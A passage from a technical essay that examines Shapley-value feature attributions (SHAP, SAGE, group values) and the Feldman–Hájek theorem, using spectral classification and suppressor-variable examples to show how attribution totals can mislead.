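"Irrelevant" can also have a purely logical meaning that applies to a single prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs whose values are enough to fix the prediction. Consider a model with two inputs that outputs 0 when the first is 0 and the second is 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. At the point (1, 1), the first input alone fixes the output, so the second is irrelevant in this sense. But if all four combinations are equally likely, the second input's SHAP value is −1/8, because knowing only that it is 1 lowers the expected output. In some models, Shapley values even rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones, and the paper argues that this is misleading. The objection is fair if the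 user wants the smallest set of inputs that fixes the prediction, but SHAP's average includes cases where the first input is unknown.

### True to the model or true to the data

Choosing between SHAP's two value functions is partly choosing which kind of importance to measure. Chen, Janizek and colleagues call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and give an example in favour of each.

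The argument for attributions that describe the model uses the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Changing an input that the bank's model ignores would achieve nothing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. No other ranking could have done better, because in a linear model an input's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the score changes when that input is set to its average. The experiment shows what interventional SHAP measures, but the argument for using it rests on the applicant's needs.

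A biologist looking for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug wants to learn about the data rather than one particular model, since many different models may fit the data equally well. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response by summing 40 of them, chosen at random, and adding noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. If the Lasso keeps the wrong gene, interventional SHAP gives the right gene no credit, whereas conditional SHAP shares the credit across the group. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP.

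The biologist could also change the model. An Elastic Net is a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, and interventional SHAP recovered more of the true genes from it than from the Lasso. Conditional SHAP took six hours of preparation on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both value functions have mathematical problems, that fixing these requires causal reasoning, and that Shapley values are in any case a poor fit for what people want from explanations. Chen, Janizek and colleagues replied that each version is meaningful in the right setting. The debate was still open when *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) appeared, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches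 to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as controversial.

The reply seems right as far as it goes, but an attribution can be true to the data and still reflect a measurement artefact. The leukaemia experiment had no such artefacts to find, because the researchers built the response from the genes themselves. If the dark signal drifted between grades of oil, the drift is part of the data, and conditional SHAP will assign it importance just as interventional SHAP does, so neither version can replace a better-designed measurement.

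### SAGE and the overfitted input

To measure importance to accuracy, the payoff has to involve the true labels. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, for this purpose. Its payoff is the reduction in the model's average loss (its prediction error) over a whole dataset:

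$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average output, and $f_S$ is its expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. By efficiency, the SAGE values add up to the total improvement over always predicting the average. Unlike mean absolute SHAP, a SAGE value can be negative when an input makes predictions worse.

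The difference is clearest for an irrelevant input that the model has fitted by accident. Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data*, worked out the linear case with independent inputs and squared error. If the model gives input $k$ the weight $\hat\beta_k$, adding it to any set of the others reduces the loss on new data by

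$$2\hat\beta_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_k) - \hat\beta_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_k)$$

Since this amount is the same for every set, it is also the input's SAGE value. An irrelevant input has no covariance with the label, which leaves only the second term, which is negative. Suppose such an input is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and has an accidental weight of 0.5. Its SAGE value is −0.25, but its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.4, the same as that of a useful input with the same weight and distribution.

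This works only on held-out data. In the training data, the accidental covariance produced the weight. If the inputs are uncorrelated there, a least-squares fit makes that covariance equal to $\hat\beta_k\mathrm{Var}(X_k)$, and the SAGE value is +0.25. Even a relevant input can have a negative SAGE value on new data. If its true weight is $\beta_k$, the formula becomes $\hat\beta_k(2\beta_k - \hat\beta_k)\mathrm{Var}(X_k)$, which is negative when the model overestimates the weight more than twofold. A negative SAGE value therefore means that the model uses an input badly, but the input may still contain information.

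Two other tests, like the operating-room example, show that loss attributions can identify inputs that have gone wrong. Covert and colleagues took a model that predicted the results of a bank's marketing calls and shifted the month code by one in the test data. The month's SAGE value fell well below where it was with correct coding. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that, in a mortality model, removing the inputs that loss attributions marked as harmful reduced the average loss, while removing inputs according to ordinary output attributions did not.

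SAGE also has difficulties in high dimensions. Covert and colleagues defined it with the conditional rule but, for practical reasons, computed it with the interventional one. This change can give a suppressor zero importance. Suppose one pixel records signal plus disturbance, a second records the disturbance alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second pixel increases the squared error by the variance of the disturbance if it is added first and reduces the error by the same amount if it is added last. Its average contribution is therefore exactly zero, even though subtracting it removes the disturbance from the prediction.

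Covert and colleagues also checked whether the sum of the SAGE values for a set of inputs predicts how well a model retrained on that set performs. The correlation was 0.99 for the bank data, which have 16 inputs, but only 0.49 for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. Scoring each pixel by how well it predicts the digit on its own did equally well.

Researchers also disagree about whether a redundant input should receive credit. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can reward inputs the model doesn't use and gives most inputs some importance, which makes the list unmanageable. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) takes the opposite view. In its example, the label is the product of two independent inputs, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise, and a third input $Q$ is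 a proxy for $Z$. None of the three predicts the label alone, and $Q$ adds nothing once $Z$ and $W$ are known, but $Q$ helps someone who has $W$ and lacks $Z$. If $Q$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $Z$, the Shapley formula gives it 13.5% of the total predictive value, compared with 23% for $Z$ and 63.5% for $W$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that this "is not an error", and they are right if the goal is to divide credit among overlapping measurements. If the goal is to decide which sensor to buy, it is more useful to know that $Q$ has zero importance given $Z$ and $W$. Sarpong and Commey similarly warn against treating a global Shapley score as an automatic rule for selecting inputs.

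### Drawing conclusions about the world

Many researchers use SHAP to answer questions about the world anyway. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME, another method for explaining individual predictions. Of these, 150 had used one of the two methods, and 42% of those drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. They typically claimed that one factor has a positive effect on an outcome or matters more than another.

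Ragodos and colleagues then simulated data in which each input had a known linear effect. SHAP and LIME often got the signs and rankings of these effects wrong, even when the model predicted well and the inputs were independent. Agreement with the true effects fell further as the number of inputs grew. Part of this mismatch follows from how SHAP is defined, because in a linear model an input with a positive effect gets a negative SHAP value whenever it is below its mean. Dividing each SHAP value by the input's deviation from its mean improved the agreement but did not make it perfect. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use SHAP to propose hypotheses about data and test them by other means.

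A blog post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, argues against giving up on such methods. It criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use an attribution method until researchers have settled exactly what it measures. It compares these methods to toasters, which are worth having even though they can give people electric shocks. In the author's experience, different explanation methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of the same model, and for a linear model, plotting SHAP values against an input's values recovers that input's slope. The author admits that the evidence from experience is anecdotal and that it isn't practical to measure whether explanations do more good than harm overall.

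The argument is reasonable, but the benefit depends on what the user does next. A SHAP map that highlights pixels below 380 nm is a good reason to measure the same oils again in random order, but it cannot establish a new chemical marker.

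## Many faint differences and how their credit adds up

Michelucci and Venturini argue that tiny differences at many wavelengths can add up to a reliable classification of the olive oils. Whether they do depends on the sum of the squared differences. The total absolute SHAP value grows with the plain sum of the differences, which can be far larger. A model can therefore get most of its accuracy from a peak while most of the total absolute SHAP value falls on the background.

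### How small gaps combine

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that, within each class, the inputs are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Input $j$ has a mean of $+\delta_j/2$ in one class and $-\delta_j/2$ in the other, so $\delta_j$ is the gap between the classes in standard deviations. A linear score $\sum_j w_j x_j$ then has class means that lie $\sum_j w_j\delta_j$ apart, and its standard deviation within each class is $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. The separation $d'$ is the ratio of the two:

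$$d' = \frac{\sum_j w_j\delta_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the squared separation to the sum of the squared gaps, and a score reaches this limit when its weights are proportional to the gaps. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the class means is right with probability $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

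Take a spectrum with one peak input, whose gap is 2, and 900 background inputs with a gap of 0.05 each.

| Inputs | Sum of squared gaps | Separation $d'$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One background input | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 51% |
| All 900 background inputs | 2.25 | 1.5 | 77% |
| The peak | 4 | 2 | 84% |
| All 901 inputs | 6.25 | 2.5 | 89% |

A single background input is almost useless, but 900 of them do nearly as well as the peak. Adding them multiplies the gap by 900 but the standard deviation of the noise by only 30 (the square root of 900). Matching the peak would take 1,600 background inputs.

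This depends heavily on the inputs being independent. Suppose every pair of background inputs has a correlation of just 0.01 within each class, perhaps because the lamp's brightness varies slightly. The separation of the 900 inputs then falls from 1.5 to 0.47, and their accuracy from 77% to 59%. Adding more such inputs would hardly help, because averaging cannot remove a disturbance that they all share. The squared separation cannot exceed $0.05^2/0.01 = 0.25$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 60%.

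The model also has to learn the weights. If it estimates each of the 900 gaps separately from 10 training examples per class, the errors in the estimates are much larger than the gaps, and its accuracy on new examples is only about 53%. With 500 examples per class, accuracy rises to about 68%. A model does better if it can treat all the gaps as having the same sign and size, because then it only has to add up the inputs.

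The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the olive oils. If pixels were independent and the grades equally common, 80% accuracy from 15 to 20 pixels would require a gap between the grades of about 0.4 standard deviations in each pixel. That gap is hard to see in a plot, but it is not "infinitesimal", the word Michelucci and Venturini use. The gap would have to be larger still if a forest trained on fewer than 20 oils combined the pixels imperfectly.

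### Classes that differ only in spread

Two classes can have equal means in every input and still be separable. Suppose that all inputs are independent with a mean of 0, and that their standard deviation is 1 in one class and 1.1 in the other. No linear score can tell the classes apart, because its mean is the same in both. The sum of the squared inputs can. With $n$ inputs of standard deviation $\sigma$, this sum averages $n\sigma^2$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}\,\sigma^2$, so its relative spread shrinks as $n$ grows. The best threshold on the sum gives these accuracies:

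| Number of inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54% |
| 50 | 68% |
| 500 | 93% |
| 5,000 | about one error in a million |

Michelucci and Venturini illustrate the effect by drawing random vectors from these two distributions and plotting their lengths, which concentrate around $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. With two inputs, the two sets of lengths overlap almost completely. With 5,000, they cluster around 70.7 and 77.8 and barely overlap.

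They also ran classifiers on simulated noise. One was quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution to each class and picks the more likely one. They used up to 5,000 inputs and differences in standard deviation from 0 to 2. Accuracy rose with both, as the theory predicts. When they made neighbouring inputs strongly correlated (0.95), accuracy rose more slowly. They attribute this to the correlation, but the correlation does not change the best possible accuracy. Its pattern was the same in both classes, so a classifier that knew the pattern could remove it with a linear transformation, leaving independent inputs with the same ratio of standard deviations. The slower rise reflects the classifier's difficulty in learning the pattern.

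Some of the differences in the article's other simulations are larger than its description suggests. In one simulation, each class had 100 examples with 50 inputs of skewed noise, and four kinds of model approached perfect accuracy over wide ranges of differences the article calls "tiny". The article expresses changes in the mean as a fraction of the mean, which was 10, while the noise had a standard deviation of about 1. A 5% change is therefore about half a standard deviation in every input. For 50 independent normal inputs, a change of half a standard deviation in each separates the classes by 3.5 standard deviations and gives an accuracy of 96%.

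In another simulation, Michelucci and Venturini generated spectra with a single peak at a random position in both classes, then added noise with a mean of 0 in one class and 0.01 in the other. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so the class means differed by one standard deviation at each point. Random forests reached nearly 100% accuracy with a few tens of points. Nearest-neighbour classifiers levelled off at 93–95% and single decision trees at about 80%, so how much of the available separation is used depends on the type of model.

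They also compared peaks of different widths (7 and 9 units) and found that accuracy rose with the number of points. This is weaker evidence that faint differences add up, because they added no noise to these spectra. A few exact points on a curve of known shape are enough to work out its width, so the rise in accuracy mostly reflects how easily each model learned the shape.

The control experiment is the most useful for judging the broader claim. Michelucci and Venturini drew both classes from the same distribution of peaks, with no added difference. Four kinds of model scored between 50% and 54%, as expected from guessing. A large number of inputs doesn't separate the classes unless there are differences between them to add up.

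### What the Feldman–Hájek theorem requires

In 1958, Jacob Feldman and Jaroslav Hájek independently proved the theorem behind the argument, that any two Gaussian measures are either equivalent or mutually singular. Gaussian measures extend the normal distribution to infinitely many inputs. Two measures are equivalent if they give zero probability to exactly the same sets of outcomes. They are mutually singular if some set of outcomes has probability 1 under one measure and 0 under the other, in which case a classifier could in principle tell them apart without error.

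Santoro, Waghmare and Panaretos (2025), in *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon*, give the exact conditions. Let the measures have means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and covariance operators $S_1$ and $S_2$, the infinite-dimensional counterparts of covariance matrices. The measures are equivalent if and only if all of the following hold:

- $S_1^{1/2}$ and $S_2^{1/2}$ have the same range, known as the Cameron–Martin space.
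- The difference $m_1 - m_2$ lies in that space.
- $S_1 = S_2^{1/2}(I + H)S_2^{1/2}$, where $I + H$ is positive and $H$ is a Hilbert–Schmidt operator, which for this purpose means that the squares of its eigenvalues have a finite sum.

For independent inputs, these conditions reduce to two sums:

$$\sum_j \delta_j^2 < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \left(\frac{\sigma_{1j}^2}{\sigma_{2j}^2} - 1\right)^2 < \infty$$

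Here $\sigma_{1j}$ and $\sigma_{2j}$ are the standard deviations of input $j$ in the two classes. If both sums are finite, the classes overlap and some errors are unavoidable. If either sum is infinite, perfect classification is possible. Vidal (2026), in *An Operator-Theoretic Characterization of Gaussian Measure Singularity Under Mean Shifts*, credits Shepp with separating the contributions of the covariances and the means in this way.

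When the inputs are correlated but both classes have the same covariance, one can convert the inputs into uncorrelated components and divide the gap in each component by that component's standard deviation to get $\delta_j$. The sum of squares then works as before. *On the use of reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces in functional classification* (Berrendero, Cuevas and Torrecilla, 2015), which builds on earlier work by Delaigle and Hall, shows that the best accuracy for two equally common classes is $\Phi\big(\tfrac12\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2}\big)$ if the sum is finite and 100% if it is infinite. This is the same formula that gave 89% for the 901 inputs.

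Michelucci and Venturini describe the theorem more loosely, writing that in infinite dimensions "even the smallest difference in mean or covariance" makes two distributions mutually singular. This is true when the difference recurs at the same relative size in every input. Santoro and colleagues note that in infinite dimensions, multiplying a Gaussian variable by any factor above 1, however close to 1, gives a distribution that is mutually singular with the original. Cuesta-Albertos and Dutta (2016), in *On Perfect Classification for Gaussian Processes*, likewise achieve perfect classification of two classes that have equal means and differ only in overall scale.

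Even when infinitely many inputs differ between the classes, the best possible accuracy can stay well below 100%. Suppose the gap between the classes is 1 in the first input, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The squared gaps add up to only $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the separation is 1.28 and the best possible accuracy is about 74%. The first input alone gives 69% and the first ten give 73%, so the rest add less than one percentage point.

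Even an infinite sum may be of little practical help. Cuesta-Albertos and Dutta consider gaps that shrink more slowly, like $1/\sqrt{j}$, whose squares have an infinite sum. The classes are then mutually singular, and a linear classifier becomes perfect in the limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the classifier is 91% accurate with 900 inputs and would need about 1.4 billion to reach 99%. A given method may also fail to find the perfect rule that the theorem guarantees. Cuesta-Albertos and Dutta show that their own classifier, which uses the average standardised distance from each class, is useless for these classes.

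Adding pixels to a detector doesn't necessarily add information either. Berrendero and colleagues discuss noise that follows Brownian motion, a continuous version of a random walk. For such noise, the squared separation is the integral of the squared slope of the mean difference between the classes. Suppose this noise accumulates along a detector of length 1, and the mean difference rises steadily from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. The slope is 1 everywhere, so the separation is 1 and the accuracy is 69%. If we divide the detector into $n$ steps, the gap between the classes in each step is $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. The squares of these gaps add up to 1 for any $n$, so a million pixels would separate the classes no better than a single reading at the far end.

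A real spectrum has a finite number of inputs. If each has some noise of its own, two normal distributions are always equivalent and so always overlap. The important quantity for a spectrum with 1,024 pixels is the size of the sum over those pixels, which the theorem does not determine.

### The extension to mixtures

Spectra rarely follow a normal distribution, so Michelucci and Venturini rely on an extension to Gaussian mixtures, in which each example comes from one of several normal distributions chosen at random. *The Feldman-Hájek Dichotomy for Countable Gaussian Mixtures* (Michelucci, 2026) proves that two mixtures are mutually singular if every component of one is singular to every component of the other.

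The proof constructs the separating set. For each pair of components, one from each class, some set has probability 1 under the first and probability 0 under the second. For each component of the first class, intersecting its sets over all components of the second gives a set that still has probability 1 under that component and has probability 0 under every component of the second class. The union of these intersections has probability 1 under every component of the first class and probability 0 under every component of the second.

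Michelucci explains that a single equivalent pair of components is enough to prevent perfect separation. If 10% of each class comes from the same normal distribution, no classifier can do better than guess on those examples, so at least 5% of all its answers will be wrong, however many inputs there are. The extension covers more kinds of data than the original theorem, but its requirements are no weaker, because each pair of components has to satisfy the original conditions for singularity.

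Michelucci and Venturini go further and argue that the result applies to "essentially any dataset", because mixtures can approximate any distribution as closely as one likes. This doesn't follow, because two approximations can be mutually singular when the distributions they approximate are not. Suppose that two classes have the same normal distribution in infinitely many dimensions, and that we approximate the first with a distribution 0.1% too wide in every direction and the second with one 0.1% too narrow. By the scaling result of Santoro and colleagues, these approximations are mutually singular, and they would remain so for any smaller nonzero error. The approximations would be perfectly separable even though the classes are identical, and identical classes stay at chance in the control experiment.

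The theory thus supports the narrower claim that a model can classify well from many faint differences if there are enough of them for their squares to sum to a large total, the noise in different inputs is sufficiently independent, and the model can learn the pattern from its training data.

### SHAP values for the same example

The best linear score for the 901 inputs weights each input by its gap, $\delta_j$, and this score equals the log-odds of the class. Each input has an overall mean of zero, so its SHAP value under the formula for linear models is $\delta_j x_j$.

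| Measure | Peak | 900 background inputs | Larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP of one input | 2.33 | 0.04 | Peak, 58 to 1 |
| Region total | 2.33 | 35.9 | Background, 15 to 1 |
| Group value, averaged over examples | 2.33 | 1.52 | Peak, 1.5 to 1 |
| Accuracy alone | 84% | 77% | Peak |

In a plot of mean absolute SHAP for each input, the peak would stand out from a low, flat background. Adding up the same values by region makes the background appear to matter fifteen times as much as the peak. The region total (the sum of mean absolute SHAP over a region) and the group value (the credit that the region gets as a single player) use the same model and data. They differ only in that the region total takes absolute values before adding, while the group value takes them afterwards.

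The signs matter because the noise in a background input is much larger than its gap. In the class with the higher means, a background input averages 0.025 with a standard deviation of 1, so it is positive only 51% of the time. In a typical example from this class, about 459 of the 900 background SHAP values are positive and 441 are negative. The positive values add up to about 18.5 points and the negative ones to about −17.4, so the background moves the score by about 1.1 points on average. The region total ignores the signs and adds up the sizes of all these values, which gives 35.9 points.

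For faint inputs, mean absolute SHAP is close to $0.8\,|\delta_j|$, so the region total grows with the sum of the gaps:

$$\text{region total} \approx 0.8\sum_j|\delta_j| \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad d'^2 = \sum_j\delta_j^2$$

Halving every gap and quadrupling the number of inputs leaves the separation unchanged but doubles the region total. If $n$ equally faint inputs have a combined separation of $d'$, their region total is about $0.8\sqrt{n}\,d'$. A single input with a gap of 1.5 would separate the classes exactly as well as the 900 background inputs combined, but its total would be 1.52 instead of 35.9.

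The group value does not depend on $n$ in this way. A region's signed SHAP values add up to a normal variable with mean $\pm d'^2/2$ and standard deviation $d'$, where $d'$ is the separation of that region alone. The average size of this sum therefore depends only on $d'$. For independent inputs and the best linear score, ranking regions by group value gives the same order as ranking them by the accuracy each achieves alone.

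A second calculation uses accuracy instead of the score as the payoff, with the peak and the background as the two players. The peak adds 34 percentage points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is about 23 points. The background adds 27 or 5 points, so its value is about 16. The ratio is 1.4 to 1 in favour of the peak, close to the 1.5 to 1 from the group values.

A region can have a large total even when it is nearly useless for classification. The total for just 59 background inputs exceeds the peak's 2.33 points, although those inputs alone would classify only 58% of examples correctly. If all 900 gaps were ten times smaller (0.005), the background would be 53% accurate, but its region total would be 3.6, still above the peak's, while its group value would be 0.12.

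Using windows of equal width does not solve the problem. Suppose one window contains the peak and 399 background inputs, and another contains 400 background inputs. Their region totals are 18.3 and 16.0, so they look almost equally important. But a classifier using only the first window would be correct on 87% of examples, compared with 69% for the second. The windows' group values, 2.8 and 0.9, also differ much more than their totals. So even if the olive-oil map had come from one forest trained on the whole spectrum, similar totals for the noise and the peaks would not have shown that the forest relied on them equally.

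The problem also arises when classes differ only in spread. With 500 inputs and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the best score is a multiple of the sum of the inputs' squares. The sign of an input's SHAP value depends on whether its square is above or below average. The region total is about 46 points and the group value is about 4.7.

These ratios apply only to the best score for idealised data. A random forest does not compute a weighted sum, and it may split on only a small fraction of the pixels. The peak in a real spectrum also covers many pixels, so its region total is inflated too. If the peak consisted of 100 independent inputs with gaps of 0.2, its accuracy would still be 84%, but its region total would be 16. The background's total would then be about twice the peak's, instead of 15 times. Comparisons of region totals are therefore most misleading when one region has a few strong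 inputs and the other has many weak ones.

### Treating a region as one player

One can make each region a player from the start, rather than summing the SHAP values of its inputs afterwards. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the Shapley formula to groups of inputs. The program reveals or hides all the inputs in a group together, and the resulting values keep the usual properties, including efficiency. This also takes much less computation. A spectrum with five regions has only 32 possible sets of regions, so exact calculation is easy.

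For conditional SHAP, Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's value equals the sum of its members' signed SHAP values if two conditions hold. The model's score must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups must be statistically independent. Under the interventional rule, the first condition is sufficient because that rule ignores the relation between known and unknown inputs. A linear score always satisfies this condition, so we can calculate the background's group value in the example by adding up its SHAP values.

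Adding up the SHAP values of a group's inputs can give a different result from calculating the group's value directly when inputs from different groups interact. Suppose a model adds 6 points only if inputs A, B and C are all present. Each input has a SHAP value of 2, so A and B together have 4. If A and B form one group and C another, each group gets 3, because the model adds the points only when both groups are present. Trees often combine several inputs along a path, so analysts explaining a forest should calculate group values directly.

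Jullum and colleagues tested how much this matters in simulations with ten normally distributed inputs in three or five groups. For linear models, the difference between the two calculations grew as the correlation between inputs increased. They also report a large difference for a non-linear model with independent inputs. But every interaction in that model involves only two inputs, and in that case the two calculations should agree exactly, so the reported difference is probably an error from estimating the payoffs with 1,000 random draws.

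### Spectral zones

Contreras, Winterfeld and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to Raman spectra in *Spectral Zones-Based SHAP/LIME*. These spectra record how molecules scatter laser light and usually contain many narrow peaks. Contreras and Bocklitz (2024) had presented the method at a conference earlier that year in *Spectral zones based SHAP*. They object mainly that ordinary SHAP changes the intensity at one wavenumber (a position in the spectrum) while leaving its neighbours alone, which would not happen in a real measurement. Their version replaces a whole zone, for example with the same zone from another spectrum.

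The researchers bought seven bottles of each of eight kinds of cooking oil and measured the spectrum of each bottle ten times. They trained a neural network on four bottles of each kind and tested it on the other three. The network's recall, the share of an oil's test spectra that it identified correctly, averaged 81% across the eight oils. A simple linear method did about as well.

They then explained the network's score for one correctly classified spectrum of sesame oil. The score was 0.915 and the average score was 0.106, which left 0.809 to divide. They compared two approximate versions of SHAP for the 584 individual inputs with zone-based SHAP.

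| Method | Players | Share of the 0.809 outside the top nine |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 584 wavenumbers | 65.5% |
| Sampling SHAP | 584 wavenumbers | 56.8% |
| Zone-based SHAP | 22 zones | 11.12% |

These shares are sums of signed values, so cancellation does not inflate them. A standard SHAP plot, which shows the nine most important wavenumbers, therefore leaves out more than half of the explanation. Some of the difference between wavenumbers and zones is expected, because nine is a much larger part of 22 zones than of 584 wavenumbers. If the credit were spread evenly, 59% of it would lie outside any nine zones and 98.5% outside any nine wavenumbers.

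The individual SHAP values also alternated in sign between neighbours. In one map, the value at 1661 cm⁻¹ was the second-largest positive value, while those at 1658 and 1664 cm⁻¹ were the two largest negative values. The spectrometer had a resolution of 4 cm⁻¹, so these three inputs measure nearly the same thing, and their opposite signs would be hard to explain chemically. Zone-based SHAP gives a single value for the whole peak. The three most important zones contained the three positions that had dominated the other two maps, and all three are near known peaks of oils and fats.

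Grouping also made the global ranking less repetitive. For coconut oil, 12 of the 20 top-ranked wavenumbers were close to just two peaks. The ranking by zones covered all nine peaks the researchers had listed.

Contreras and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that the network uses adequate information and has no bias. They placed the zone boundaries at the valleys between peaks, so a zone will usually contain a peak whatever the network relies on. The agreement with known chemistry therefore comes partly from how they defined the zones. A stronger test would include zones known to contain no signal and check whether those zones get little credit.

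### Who draws the boundaries

The main objection to group values is that the user has to choose the groups. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other, but acknowledge that there is "no gold standard" and recommend trying several groupings. Contreras and colleagues also let users define the zones from their own knowledge.

The number of groups an analyst divides the background into can change whether the peak or the background appears more important. In the example with 901 inputs, the peak has a group value of 2.33, and the analyst compares this with the sum of the background groups' absolute values, which depends on how the background is divided.

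| Number of background groups | Average group value | Sum over the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 3.70 |
| 900 | 0.04 | 35.9 |

The peak gets more credit than the background when the background is one group, but less when the background is split into four. Each row is correct for its grouping, but only the first treats the background as a whole. To compare the whole background with the peak, an analyst has to either make the background a single group or add its signed values for each example before taking absolute values.

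This is straightforward when there are two regions specified in advance. It is harder when the aim is to discover which parts of a spectrum matter. Narrow Raman peaks provide natural boundaries, but a featureless background has none, and a valley rule could split its random ups and downs into many small zones. An analyst could also enlarge a favoured region until its group value exceeded those of the other regions. Fixing the boundaries before calculating any SHAP values prevents this, though the result still depends on where the boundaries are.

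## Inputs unrelated to the label that help the model

In the example with 901 inputs, every background input differed slightly between the two classes. A suppressor is an input that doesn't differ between the classes at all but can still raise a model's accuracy and receive a large SHAP value. For more than a decade, Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues in Berlin have argued that most attribution methods are unfit for their main uses because they assign importance to such inputs.

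### How an input without information can help

A suppressor helps the model because it is related to another input that carries information about the label. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simulation, the glucose reading averages 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast alone does not help with the diagnosis, because 15% of patients have diabetes whatever they eat. But if the reading is 139, the chance of diabetes is 91% after 60 grams of carbohydrate and only 0.3% after 110 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading.

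Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like this glucose reading, a collider. Its causes can be independent but become related once its value is known. A good model therefore uses breakfast size, and a large breakfast gets a Shapley value that lowers the predicted risk of diabetes. Someone who took these values as facts about health might conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

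The same structure is common in measurements. A model that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity recorded just before the stimulus, which contains no response. In photographs, the lighting could help a model in the same way, as could a watermark that overlaps the object. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) test the watermark case in *Feature salience*.

### A peak and its baseline

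Suppose a spectrum has ten peak inputs and one baseline input. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with even odds, and a disturbance $D$, such as a drifting offset, is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Each peak input $p_j$ reads $y + D$ plus a tiny amount of independent noise. The baseline input $b$ reads $D$ alone. The best linear score is the peak average minus the baseline:

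$$f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j - b \approx y$$

This score is right almost every time. Without the baseline, the best possible accuracy is $\Phi(1/3)$, or about 63%. The baseline alone gives 50%.

By the linear formula, each peak input has an interventional SHAP value of $p_j/10$, and the baseline has a value of $-b$. Three measurements show how these values combine:

| Label | Disturbance | SHAP, ten peak inputs together | SHAP, baseline | Score |
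|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +4 | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| +1 | −4 | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

In the second and third measurements, the peak inputs push the score towards the wrong class and the baseline corrects the score. This happens in 37% of measurements. Over many measurements, the mean absolute SHAP value is about 2.4 for the baseline and 0.25 for each peak input. A ranking of individual inputs would therefore put the baseline first, with more than nine times the importance of each peak input, even though the baseline is independent of the label.

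The values are this large because interventional SHAP combines the peaks of one measurement with the baseline of another. The two disturbances no longer cancel, so the scores of these hybrid inputs vary with a standard deviation above 4, while real scores stay close to +1 or −1.

The baseline ranks so far ahead because ten inputs share the credit for the peak. As a group, the peak inputs have a value of 2.5, slightly more than the baseline, and if there were only one peak input, it would have the same value. With one informative input, one suppressor and the best linear weights, the suppressor always has the smaller mean absolute SHAP value under the interventional rule.

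A suppressor can have the largest weight in a model without having the largest SHAP value. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed a case with two measurement channels in which the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. But the uninformative channel varies much less, so its mean absolute SHAP value is only about 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the informative one. A suppressor is most likely to top a SHAP ranking when the signal is spread over many redundant inputs, as in a spectrum with broad peaks.

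### Why conditional SHAP does not help

Conditional SHAP accounts for the relation between the peaks and the baseline, so one might expect it to give the baseline no credit. We can check this by averaging each input's SHAP values over many measurements, counting a value as positive if it moves the score towards the true class and negative if it moves the score away. This average is the input's expected credit, and the expected credits of all the inputs add up to 1.

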